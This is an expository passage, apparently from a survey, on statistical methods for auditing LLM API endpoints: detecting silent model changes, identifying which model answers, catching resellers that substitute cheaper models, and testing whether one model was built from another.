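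In tests on a model that the researchers ran themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit weights at the next hourly check. It needed evidence accumulated over 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because a single check was too weak.

When quality fell in only one topic, Li's monitor, which tracks quality scores, never detected the drop using a single bet on the overall average, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the answers. It did detect the drop using a separate bet for each topic, with the threshold raised to account for the number of bets.

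### Documented changes

AI services were changing over time before large language models were in wide use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that found significant shifts in a third of the machine learning services it tested. In 2023, the same three researchers published the best-known study of ChatGPT's drift. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), that study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June.

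*Test Before You Deploy* says that this happened without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions. The study is therefore evidence that an update can break a customer's software, not that the provider secretly changed a model. The measure is also narrow, since correct code fails if the reply adds formatting around it.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem gives a detailed public account of unannounced changes to a deployed service. On August 5, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Updates on August 25 and 26 introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and the other could discard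 the most probable token.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed across platforms. The company opened an investigation in late August and began deploying fixes on September 2.

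An outside monitor would also have had trouble detecting the fault. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a tester sending 15 requests an hour had about an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server in any given hour. Confirming so small a shift takes tens of thousands of answers, unless the faulty ones contain something the healthy model almost never writes, such as the stray Thai characters. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a faulty server was likely to return to it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing.

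Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes made to the tool between March 4 and April 16, 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing found no harm from the instruction, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. The API was unaffected, so a monitor testing it would correctly have reported no change while Claude Code users got worse results.

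Outside monitoring suggests that changes are common but that their frequency varies by provider. The log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year overall, with 2.2 at Fireworks and 0.4 at xAI. Leshin and colleagues monitored one open-weight model, Kimi K2, at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change. Constant variation, for example from requests going to different machines, is a more likely explanation for DeepInfra's results than a new model every few hours.

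### Causes and consequences of a detected change

An alarm means that the answers have probably changed, which can happen for several reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in the users' prompts, the model, the documents and tools it uses, and the rules for refusing requests. A fixed set of test prompts rules out the first cause, but telling the others apart usually requires the provider's help. In December 2025, Stability Monitor correctly flagged a change at an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, although the model had not been replaced. The company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

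The tester's own tools can also change. Many companies use one AI model to grade another, and an update to the grader can look like a decline in the product. To detect this, Li has the current grader rescore a fixed set of human-scored answers at regular intervals. A change in the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in their scores points to the grader. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the grader, the method attributed the shift to the grader in all 60 runs. With stricter grading instructions, it did so in 110 of 120.

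A test for any difference between two distributions also doesn't show whether quality rose or fell. The test that separated Llama from Aya was responding to better translations. A tester who cares only about decline can bet on decline alone. Li's null hypothesis, for example, is that the average score has not fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, so an improvement does not count as evidence against it. This requires a score that reflects quality, and reliable scores often need human labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) reduces the cost of labelling by predicting the labels, paying people to check a chosen sample, and betting on the corrected values. Because the test can stop early, a clear result needs fewer paid labels.

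## Identifying a model from short answers

When an equality test detects a difference, the customer still doesn't know which model is answering. Identification, also called fingerprinting, finds the closest match in a catalogue of known models.

As with Llama and its fine-tuned copy, identification and equality testing need opposite signals. An identification method should still recognize a model served at 8 bits or with an added system prompt, so it needs response patterns that survive such changes, while an equality test needs patterns that change with them. For example, responses to border prompts can change after a single step of fine-tuning, which makes them useless as a lasting signature.

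*LLMmap* (2024) describes an early method that sends a model eight specially written questions and uses a trained neural network to compare its replies with those of 42 known model versions. The method identified the correct version about 95% of the time. In *FLIPS* (2026), Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues tested the method on models whose weights had been edited to disable refusals of harmful requests. It usually matched the edited models to their originals, as its design intends, but a regulator who had approved an original would want to know about the edit.

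Richardeau and colleagues count every combination of weights, system prompt and sampling settings as a separate instance. They prompt each instance for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and train a classifier on 57 statistics of each sequence, many of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators. With 32 sequences, the classifier identified the correct instance 77% of the time, out of 237 instances built from 25 models. An adapted version of LLMmap was correct at most 33% of the time.

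### From one-word answers to a name

Different models favor different answers to the same question. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models 30 times each for a random number from 1 to 100. Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A single 42 could therefore come from GPT-4o or Qwen3-Max. Ten 42s in a row would point to Qwen3-Max, and a single 37 would make Qwen3-Max very unlikely.

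Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, extends this to 96 everyday questions, such as "Name a smell", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Each of 94 models answered every question about eight times, and the counts form its profile. The estimated probability that a model gives a certain answer is

$$\frac{n+0.1}{N+0.1\,V}$$

where *n* is the number of times the answer appears in the model's profile for that question, *N* is the number of answers in the profile, and *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. Eight samples can easily miss an answer that a model sometimes gives, and the added 0.1 keeps its probability above zero.

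Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, with eight stored answers per question, and *V* is 10 for every question. The denominator is then 9. The counts below are invented.

| Question | Endpoint's answer | Count in A's profile | Count in B's profile | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a smell | petrichor | 6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.011 |
| Name a color | blue | 7 | 8 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
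| Name a bird | robin | 2 | 6 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.125 for A and 0.0068 for B, so A is about 18 times as likely as B to give these three answers. Nearly all of the evidence comes from "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground), while "blue" hardly matters because both models give that answer. If A and B were the only candidates and equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is answering would be 95%.

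Parikh does the same for all 94 models, adding logarithms instead of multiplying. One answer to each of 10 random questions identifies the exact model 54.5% of the time. Accuracy rises to 92.5% with 40 questions and 98.4% with all 96, while a random guess would be right 1.1% of the time. With 40 answers on a common set of questions, the likelihood calculation was right 92% of the time, compared with 76% for counting matches with each model's most common answer and 65% for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence does worse because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution, and counting matches does worse because it ignores the occasional odd answers that distinguish models most.

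A provider's system prompt makes identification harder. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16.

Bruckner uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for a narrower task, checking whether an endpoint serves the model it claims to serve. The study covers 165 models and ten tasks in four languages, with up to 30 answers for each combination. At the threshold where the test misjudges honest and false claims equally often, the error rate is 7.3%. It rises to 10.6% with only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 answers.

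An error rate of 7.3% is high for a check used to accuse providers of serving the wrong model. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the check would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 66 of the 900 honest ones. Errors would probably be more frequent in practice, because Bruckner's honest trials compared two halves of answers from the same collection, and the check was less accurate when the reference came from a different provider.

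### When the right model is missing from the list

If the endpoint in the example ran a third model, C, the result would still be A. Parikh's method always labels an unlisted model as the most similar listed one, and Parikh has not tested a way to reject a poor match.

One remedy is to name a model only if it fits the answers well enough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which identifies models from short random strings of digits or other symbols. A classifier gives each answer a probability for every known model, and IRIS averages these over the answers. If the highest average is lower than in 95% of trials with known models, IRIS reports the model as unknown. This rule also reports known models as unknown about 5% of the time.

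Detecting a substitution is easier than identifying the substitute, because detection mainly requires good samples of the claimed model. In one test where 30% of requests went to a substitute, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time when the substitute was in its catalogue and 78% of the time when it was not.

Recognizing an unlisted configuration of a listed model is much harder. When 10% of the instances were missing from Richardeau and colleagues' catalogue, their method flagged 41% of the missing ones, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Among 1,000 endpoints, 100 of them unlisted, it would raise 41 correct flags and about 137 false ones.

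### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026 Parikh asked endpoints for open models on OpenRouter all 96 questions, four times each. The audit cost $7.20 and produced usable results for 96 endpoints, 92 of which matched their advertised model.

An endpoint can fail an equality test and still be identified as its claimed model. Parikh used the same answers to compare each endpoint with other providers of the same model in a permutation test, and 22 endpoints differed significantly. These included the four mismatches, but the other 18 matched their claimed model. The reasoning setting is one source of such differences. Of the 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did and one did so on 38% of calls. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also compared providers of one open-weight model in pairs and distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs.

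The clearest mismatch was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers fitted Google's Gemma 4 31B best, and Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. When asked for its name, the endpoint replied "Gemma 4" in two of three samples. The provider also billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, the same counts that Gemma's providers bill. Maverick's tokenizer gives 15, 40 and 21. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not address the token counts, which OpenRouter reproduced. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week.

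An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 matched the older Kimi K2 instead. It answered without reasoning, whereas other providers' endpoints reasoned on every call. When Parikh switched reasoning off at those endpoints, the three that returned one-word answers also matched Kimi K2. The first endpoint probably had reasoning switched off, although the answers can't rule out that it served the older model.

The remaining two cases are unresolved. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 matched the newer Mistral Small 2603 in two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer release under the old name, or the fixed text that the endpoint adds to every request may have changed the answers. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Qwen 3.8 27B in the audit and Grok 4.5 in two later runs. Because the match changed between runs, it is weak evidence for either model. Such a change would be expected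 if the catalogue lacked the right profile.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* identifies a model using facts that the model only just knows. Most models give the same answers to easy questions, and their answers to very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. On some questions of intermediate difficulty, a model gives the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. For example, GPT-5.4 repeatedly gives 126 °C as the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane.

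The auditor asks the official endpoint to propose many such questions with numerical answers, repeats each one under varied settings, and keeps those with stable answers. The auditor may also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The auditor then asks the official endpoint the remaining questions again to measure how often it disagrees with its stored answers.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the search kept 224 questions, and the official endpoint gave inconsistent answers to three of them (1.3%). Because three is a small count, the auditor uses the upper 99% confidence limit for the disagreement rate, about 4.4%. A reseller with a true rate of 4.4% would differ from the official endpoint on 16 or more questions less than 5% of the time, so the auditor rejects the claimed identity if there are at least 16 disagreements. One reseller passed with a disagreement rate of 5.4%,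 and two others failed with rates of 13.4% and 43.8%.

In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls, where the claimed model was the one answering. That result alone is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 17%. A repeat in September 2026, with new questions and 28 more controls, also produced no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%. The method missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the replacement was more expensive, because a stronger model can answer many of the same factual questions as a weaker one.

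These questions are a poor equality test. All nine endpoints serving 4-bit or 8-bit copies passed, so the questions would not help a customer who wants the full-precision weights. This tolerance is useful to someone who might accuse a reseller. Under six combinations of system prompts, temperatures and added documents, the method raised no false alarms in 30 controls, while LLMmap raised 19 and Model Equality Testing raised 29. The knowledge-boundary method's developers ran this comparison and adapted the rival methods themselves. Most of Model Equality Testing's 29 rejections were probably right by its own standard, which counts a new system prompt as a difference.

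### What audits of resellers found

The knowledge-boundary audit covered 11 reseller platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the audit, while every endpoint for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash passed. Seven platforms sold the Claude models at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced Opus endpoint failed on five of these platforms, and the higher-priced endpoint failed on one. This pattern is consistent with resellers trying to save money, although a changed setting could also cause a failure.

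In a study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to identify the replacements. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and a third reseller's GPT-4o mini matched Qwen2.5-7B. Two endpoints for DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the non-reasoning version.

The strength of the evidence from the 11 failures among 24 endpoints depends on LLMmap's false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 3% in a trial with three honest endpoints and three substitutes. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail on average. In the knowledge-boundary study, however, 5 of 16 controls failed LLMmap's test, and at that rate seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail.

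The identities of the replacement models are even less certain. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform similarly to the claimed model on standard tests, but Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% when they ran it on the same problems. It seems more likely that the endpoints served a strong model or configuration missing from the catalogue than that they served GLM-4-9B.

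Matching the claimed model does not guarantee accurate answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its claimed identity at all three resellers, yet those endpoints got only about 37% of the medical questions right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or disabled its reasoning, which would resemble the Kimi case. They also found no relation between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy.

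Customers can use evidence besides text. Token counts settled the Maverick case, for example. GateScope, the auditing system in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), checks billing, response times and behavior over several turns of conversation in addition to text.

### How many answers, and for how long

A longer reply can replace many short ones. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single response. Its classifier uses how often each number appears and the order of the numbers, and it picked the correct model out of 51 92.7% of the time from one response and 97.1% from four. *DistDNA* (2026) uses ordinary instructions and collects four answers of up to 128 tokens to each of 20 prompts.

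| Method | Catalogue | Answers per identification | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMmap* | 42 model versions | 8 | 95% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 17 models | 32 strings of eight digits | 98% |
| Richardeau and colleagues | 237 instances of 25 models | 32 sequences | 77% |
| Parikh | 94 models | 40 words | 92.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | 51 models | 1 list of 294 numbers | 92.7% |
| *DistDNA* | 106 services | 80 longer answers | 98% |

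The percentages depend on which models are in the catalogue, so they do not rank the methods. Zhang, Zhang and Qin give a rule for the number of answers required, up to a constant factor:

$$m\approx\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{I}$$

Here *K* is the number of candidates, δ is the permitted error rate, and *I* measures how much evidence one answer gives for separating the two most similar candidates. At an error rate of 5%, doubling the number of candidates from 100 to 200 increases the number of answers needed by only 9%. Adding one close relative of an existing candidate can increase it far more, because it can lower *I*, and halving *I* doubles the number of answers needed. In Parikh's tests with all 96 questions, the only remaining errors were between models of the same family.

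New releases make a catalogue incomplete within weeks. Parikh's profiles, collected from July to early October 2026, already span OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, but Claude Haiku 5.5 came out too late for the panel. Adding a model to Parikh's catalogue takes 768 one-word answers and no training, while Meng and colleagues' classifier needs dozens of long lists from each model and has to be retrained. LLMmap can add a model without retraining, but its accuracy for such models was 81%. Writing knowledge-boundary questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total.

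Stored answers from an existing model last longer, unless its provider updates it. Parikh resampled 14 models after intervals of weeks to three months, and the most common answer was unchanged on 89% of questions. The knowledge-boundary answers of all 16 models remained valid for seven weeks. After about six months, 10 of the 11 models retested still passed, but answers from GLM-5's official endpoint differed from the stored ones on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%. An auditor relying on the old answers would have accused honest resellers of GLM-5 of serving a different model.

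## Testing whether one model was built from another

Identification finds the closest match in a catalogue, but a company's new model may be in no catalogue and still be built from someone else's. The original's license may require credit or payment, and the new model may have inherited the original's flaws. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted about 2.9 million of them in July 2026. According to *modelDNA* (2026), developers may leave the field for a model's parent empty, nobody verifies what they enter, and an earlier survey found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models.

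### What counts as descent

Lineage is the descent of one model from another. In the simplest case, a developer copies a model's weights and trains them further on general text or examples of a particular task. Quantizing the weights, or pruning them by deleting the less important ones, also produces a descendant. Merging combines the weights of several models, so the result has more than one parent.

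Researchers define "built from another model" differently. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) counts only further training from a parent's weights, which gives every model exactly one parent and leaves out merges. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) also counts merged and quantized models as relatives of the original.

Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The developer never receives the teacher's weights and needs only an account with its provider. According to Chen and Du's *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorized distillation in February 2026.

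A model distilled from another often starts from a third party's open weights, so it has two origins. One model in the *Stemma* collection is a copy of Mistral 7B trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model. The collection lists it under Mistral, which is the right label for checking the license on the weights but not for finding out whose reasoning the model imitates. Distillation is best treated as partial descent, with the source of the weights and the source of the training answers reported separately.

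### Two null hypotheses

In a similarity test of lineage, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model is no more like the candidate parent than unrelated models are. In an independence test, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is statistically independent of the candidate's training run, so it would have turned out the same if that run had gone differently.

If two teams train models from scratch on the same data, each in its own random order, the models will probably resemble each other more than they resemble other companies' models. A similarity test can then correctly reject its null hypothesis even though neither model descends from the other, but an independence test should not reject. Conversely, after a great deal of further training, a descendant's answers may be no closer to its parent's than an unrelated model's are, while its weights still carry traces of the parent's training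 run.

### Counting matching next words

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a similarity test that needs only text. Their prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". Sentences with an obvious next word are useless, because nearly every model would continue them in the same way. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the candidate parent and a set of control models, which are models known to be unrelated to the suspect. The tester records only the first token of each reply at temperature 0. The agreement between the candidate *f* and the suspect *g* is the share of the *T* prompts on which these tokens match:

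$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\}$$

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The control models show how much agreement to expect by chance or from common training data. If control *i* agrees with the suspect on a share μᵢ of the prompts, the tester compares the two shares with a z-test, whose standard form is

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

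where μ̄ is the average of the two shares.

Suppose the suspect matches the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and matches three control models on 580, 570 and 450. The one-sided p-values are 0.034, 0.011 and practically zero. The Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the tester concludes that the suspect was built from the candidate. If the closest control had matched on 590 prompts, its p-value would have been 0.085 and the tester could not have drawn that conclusion.

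If the tester has no particular parent in mind, they take the base model that agrees most with the suspect and check whether its lead over every other base model is significant. Nikolić and colleagues used this harder version for their main results. They collected two sets of popular models from Hugging Face. The first contains 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 fine-tuned versions whose developers had named the parent. The second contains models below 1 billion parameters, with 57 base models, 383 derived models and 148 others with no known parent. Some family relationships in the second set were inferred from names or similar weights, so its labels are less reliable.

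In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that are correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Small models: precision | Small models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90% to 95% and recall 80% to 90%. Recall cannot rise much further, because the true parent was the most similar base model in only 93% of cases among the larger models and 89% among the small ones. Accuracy was similar with 500 prompts chosen because the base models disagree on them. These prompts are not independent random draws, so the p-values lose their usual guarantee.

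Precision falls as the number of prompts rises, because a model that wasn't built from any of the listed base models will still resemble one of them most. At about 59% agreement, a lead of one percentage point over the runner-up becomes significant after roughly 13,000 prompts, even if it reflects only similar training data. Equality tests also find trivial differences significant when samples are large. One remedy would be to require a lead larger than a margin set in advance.

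Precision is close to 100% when the tester names one candidate parent beforehand. However, the false candidates in that experiment were base models picked at random, and an accused company is more likely to dispute a case that is hard to decide.

Choosing the control models poorly harms the test more than using few prompts. When Nikolić and colleagues drew only four controls at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the small ones. The small models include specialists in medicine and programming. If the suspect writes code and none of the controls do, any other coding model looks like its parent. A control that descends from the candidate causes the opposite error. It agrees with the suspect about as often as the candidate does, so the test misses a suspect that was built from the candidate.

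### When strangers are more alike than parent and child

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that similarity can give the wrong answer even with reasonable controls. The paper uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. The group trained two versions of Pythia 1.4B separately, one on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The table shows how often other models' next tokens matched those of the version trained on the full collection.

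| Model | Relation to Pythia 1.4B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A chat fine-tune of Pythia 1.4B | child | 82% |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | trained separately | 80% |
| A fine-tune on software documentation | child | 77% |
| Phi-2, the most similar of ten controls | unrelated | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, the least similar | unrelated | 49% |

The separately trained twin is closer to Pythia 1.4B than one of the models built from Pythia 1.4B is. With the ten control models from the original study, the similarity test classified the twins as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

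Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pile as prompts, and both twins had been trained on those passages, which probably raised their agreement. But some pairs of models also agreed often on the newly written sentences that Nikolić and colleagues used as prompts. The two versions of Pythia 410M agreed 62% of the time and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed 64%, while the average pair of small base models agreed 33%.

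The test does better when the wrong candidates come from other families. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 176 open models from 16 families. The test found 91.25% of 160 true relationships with a precision of 99.32%, which works out to 146 correct reports and one false one. The 2,400 false pairings matched each derived model with the base models of the other 15 families, so they test the problem of twins only if some of those families were trained on nearly the same data.

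The objection matters more for some purposes than others. In a license dispute, reporting the twins as parent and child would be a false accusation. A hospital choosing a second model to check the first would still have good reason to be wary of pairing the twins, because their agreement is high whatever its cause.

### Evidence from the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' method tests for independence instead of similarity. It relies on language models remembering passages from late in their training slightly better than passages from early on. The researchers compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the later text. Pythia's developers had predicted the effect, but their first experiments found that order made no difference. Later work with better methods, including Kuditipudi and colleagues' study, confirmed the prediction,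 according to *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026).

The tester needs the candidate's training data and the order in which the candidate saw it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of *n* passages from the training data and note the position *t* of each one in the training order.
2. Compute the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each passage.
3. Subtract the log-probability from a reference model that is known to be independent, since some passages are easier to predict than others.
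4. Compute the rank correlation ρ between these differences and the positions.

In symbols, with *s* for the suspect's probability and *r* for the independent model's, the statistic is

$$\phi=\rho\big(\{\log s(x_i)-\log r(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big)$$

A positive correlation means that the suspect does better on passages the candidate saw late in training. The p-value assumes only that the developer shuffled the data at random before training, as is common practice, so every order was equally likely. If the suspect has no connection to the training run, its log-probabilities would have been the same under any order, so the real order should look like another random shuffle. The tester can shuffle the positions many times, recompute the correlation each time, and see where the real value ranks. The reasoning is the same as in the test with forty answers, except that the original shuffle took place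 when the developer trained the model.

The argument doesn't depend on what the data contain or how similar the models are. If the shuffling assumption holds, the false alarm rate is exactly the chosen threshold, even for a model trained separately on the same text. A version of Pythia 6.9B that EleutherAI trained from a different random seed had a p-value of 0.54. But if a developer had fed in the texts by date instead of shuffling them, an unrelated model that happened to know recent events better could also show a correlation.

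The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For large samples, the standard formula converts the correlation to a t-statistic:

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages give *t* = 1, which is not statistically significant. With 100,000 passages, *t* is 3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0008. With a million, *t* is 10 and the p-value is below 10<sup>−22</sup>.

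Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 fine-tuned versions of Pythia models and 12 of OLMo, another family with published training data. The p-value was at most 10<sup>−8</sup> for 25 of the 29 Pythia versions and below 10<sup>−4</sup> for all 12 OLMo versions. The four exceptions were all versions of the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Three of them showed little or no evidence of descent, but their fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training did not hide the origin of the larger Pythia 6.9B. After its training doubled from 70,000 steps to 140,000, the order of the data in the first half still gave a p-value of about 10<sup>−66</sup>.

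The method also exposed an error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model. According to EleutherAI's documentation, the model was trained on the collection without duplicates, but its p-value was 0.91 for that collection's order and about 10<sup>−60</sup> for the full collection's order. It was almost certainly trained on the full collection.

The test detects a connection to a training order, not to a particular set of weights. EleutherAI trained Pythia models of several sizes on the data in the same order, and the 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B models all correlate strongly with that order, although none of the three was built from another. The test could show that a suspect model comes from this group, but identifying which model would require other evidence.

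### What the training-order test costs

The number of tokens required is not entirely clear. The study's main text gives 100,000 for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo, while the appendix gives 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The appendix must be right about Pythia, which means the test used about 6.4 million tokens. One Pythia model reached a p-value of 10<sup>−135</sup>, which would take a correlation above 0.5 with only 100,000 tokens, and the study's correlations do not exceed about 0.1.

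The choice of independent reference model strongly affects these numbers. For one Pythia model with 20 million tokens, the p-value was 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and 10<sup>−19</sup> with the version of Pythia trained on the other collection. The best reference is a closely matched model, which most developers have not trained.

The test takes little compute for someone who has the suspect model's weights. Scoring a million passages with a model of 6.9 billion parameters takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor. For a commercial endpoint, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate a cost of $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. They assume 8 million passages of eight tokens and one request for each token after the first, or 56 million requests in total. At 100 requests a second, these would take six and a half days. The test would cost more on an endpoint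 that requires longer replies.

If the endpoint returns only text, the tester can send the first 16 tokens of a passage and check whether the next token matches the original. In a trial with 3 million passages and OLMo 7B, one reply per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016. Four replies per passage lowered it to about 10<sup>−6</sup>, and sixteen did not lower it further. Like prefix sampling, this test needs an endpoint that can continue arbitrary text, so it is poorly suited to services that accept only chat messages.

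The larger obstacle is that the test requires the training order, and developers of closed models and most open-weight models do not publish their training data. They can run the test privately, but outsiders cannot check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Recognizing a model from text found elsewhere

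Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to show descent from a suspect model's text alone. A developer might want to know, for example, whether a social media account runs on its model. Their simpler method counts how often short phrases from the text occur in each part of the training data and checks whether matches become more common towards the end. With text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 for 640,000 tokens, 0.025 for 1.3 million and 0.002 for 6.4 million. These are far larger samples than one account produces, though they might be enough to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from the model.

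The other method needs little text but a lot of computation beforehand. The developer goes back to a late checkpoint of the model, shuffles the remaining data several times, and repeats the end of the training run with each new order. If the suspect text comes from the original model, it should be more probable under the original than under these retrained copies. With very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave a p-value below 0.001 from 320 tokens. For OLMo 2 7B, whose developers had already trained three versions of the final stage, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the results varied widely from trial to trial because there were only two copies to compare with. In the small models, the method lost its statistical power once the suspect had been trained further on about 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

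### Wrong answers that run in the family

Most outsiders cannot run the training-order test, so similarity tests remain important. *Stemma* addresses one practical weakness of these tests, their sensitivity to chat templates. A chat service wraps each request in a template with its own instructions and markers, which changes the first token of the reply even if the underlying model is the same. When Zhang, Safronov and Martin sent plain text to every model, the test of Nikolić and colleagues scored a related pair above an unrelated pair 98.8% of the time. When each model received prompts in its recommended format, so that chat models used their templates and base models did not, this fell to 55.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

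*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions instead, because a choice between four options stays the same when the wording changes. It groups all possible questions by the answer the model would give, and calls each group a decision region. A fine-tuned model should keep most of its parent's regions.

The tester starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and asks the candidate parent each one four times, with the options in a different order each time. A question qualifies if the candidate picks the same wrong option more than half the time and clearly prefers it on average, while an unrelated model picks it less than half the time. The test uses wrong answers because good models share correct ones whatever their origin. The tester then asks the suspect model the 40 best qualifying questions in all four orders and computes the share of the 160 replies that repeat the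 candidate's wrong answer.

The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B did so on 10. On 40 questions picked at random, the counts were 32 and 21, so much of the gap comes from careful selection.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested the method on 56 models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. The models come from seven lineages in five families, and three of the lineages are Qwen. Related pairs scored higher than unrelated pairs 96.7% of the time. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected 87.8% of the 98 related pairs. On a further set with different system prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, it detected 93.5%. With plain text for every model, the older test ranked pairs slightly better (98.8% against 96.5%), so the new method's main advantage is that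 it works on ordinary chat services.

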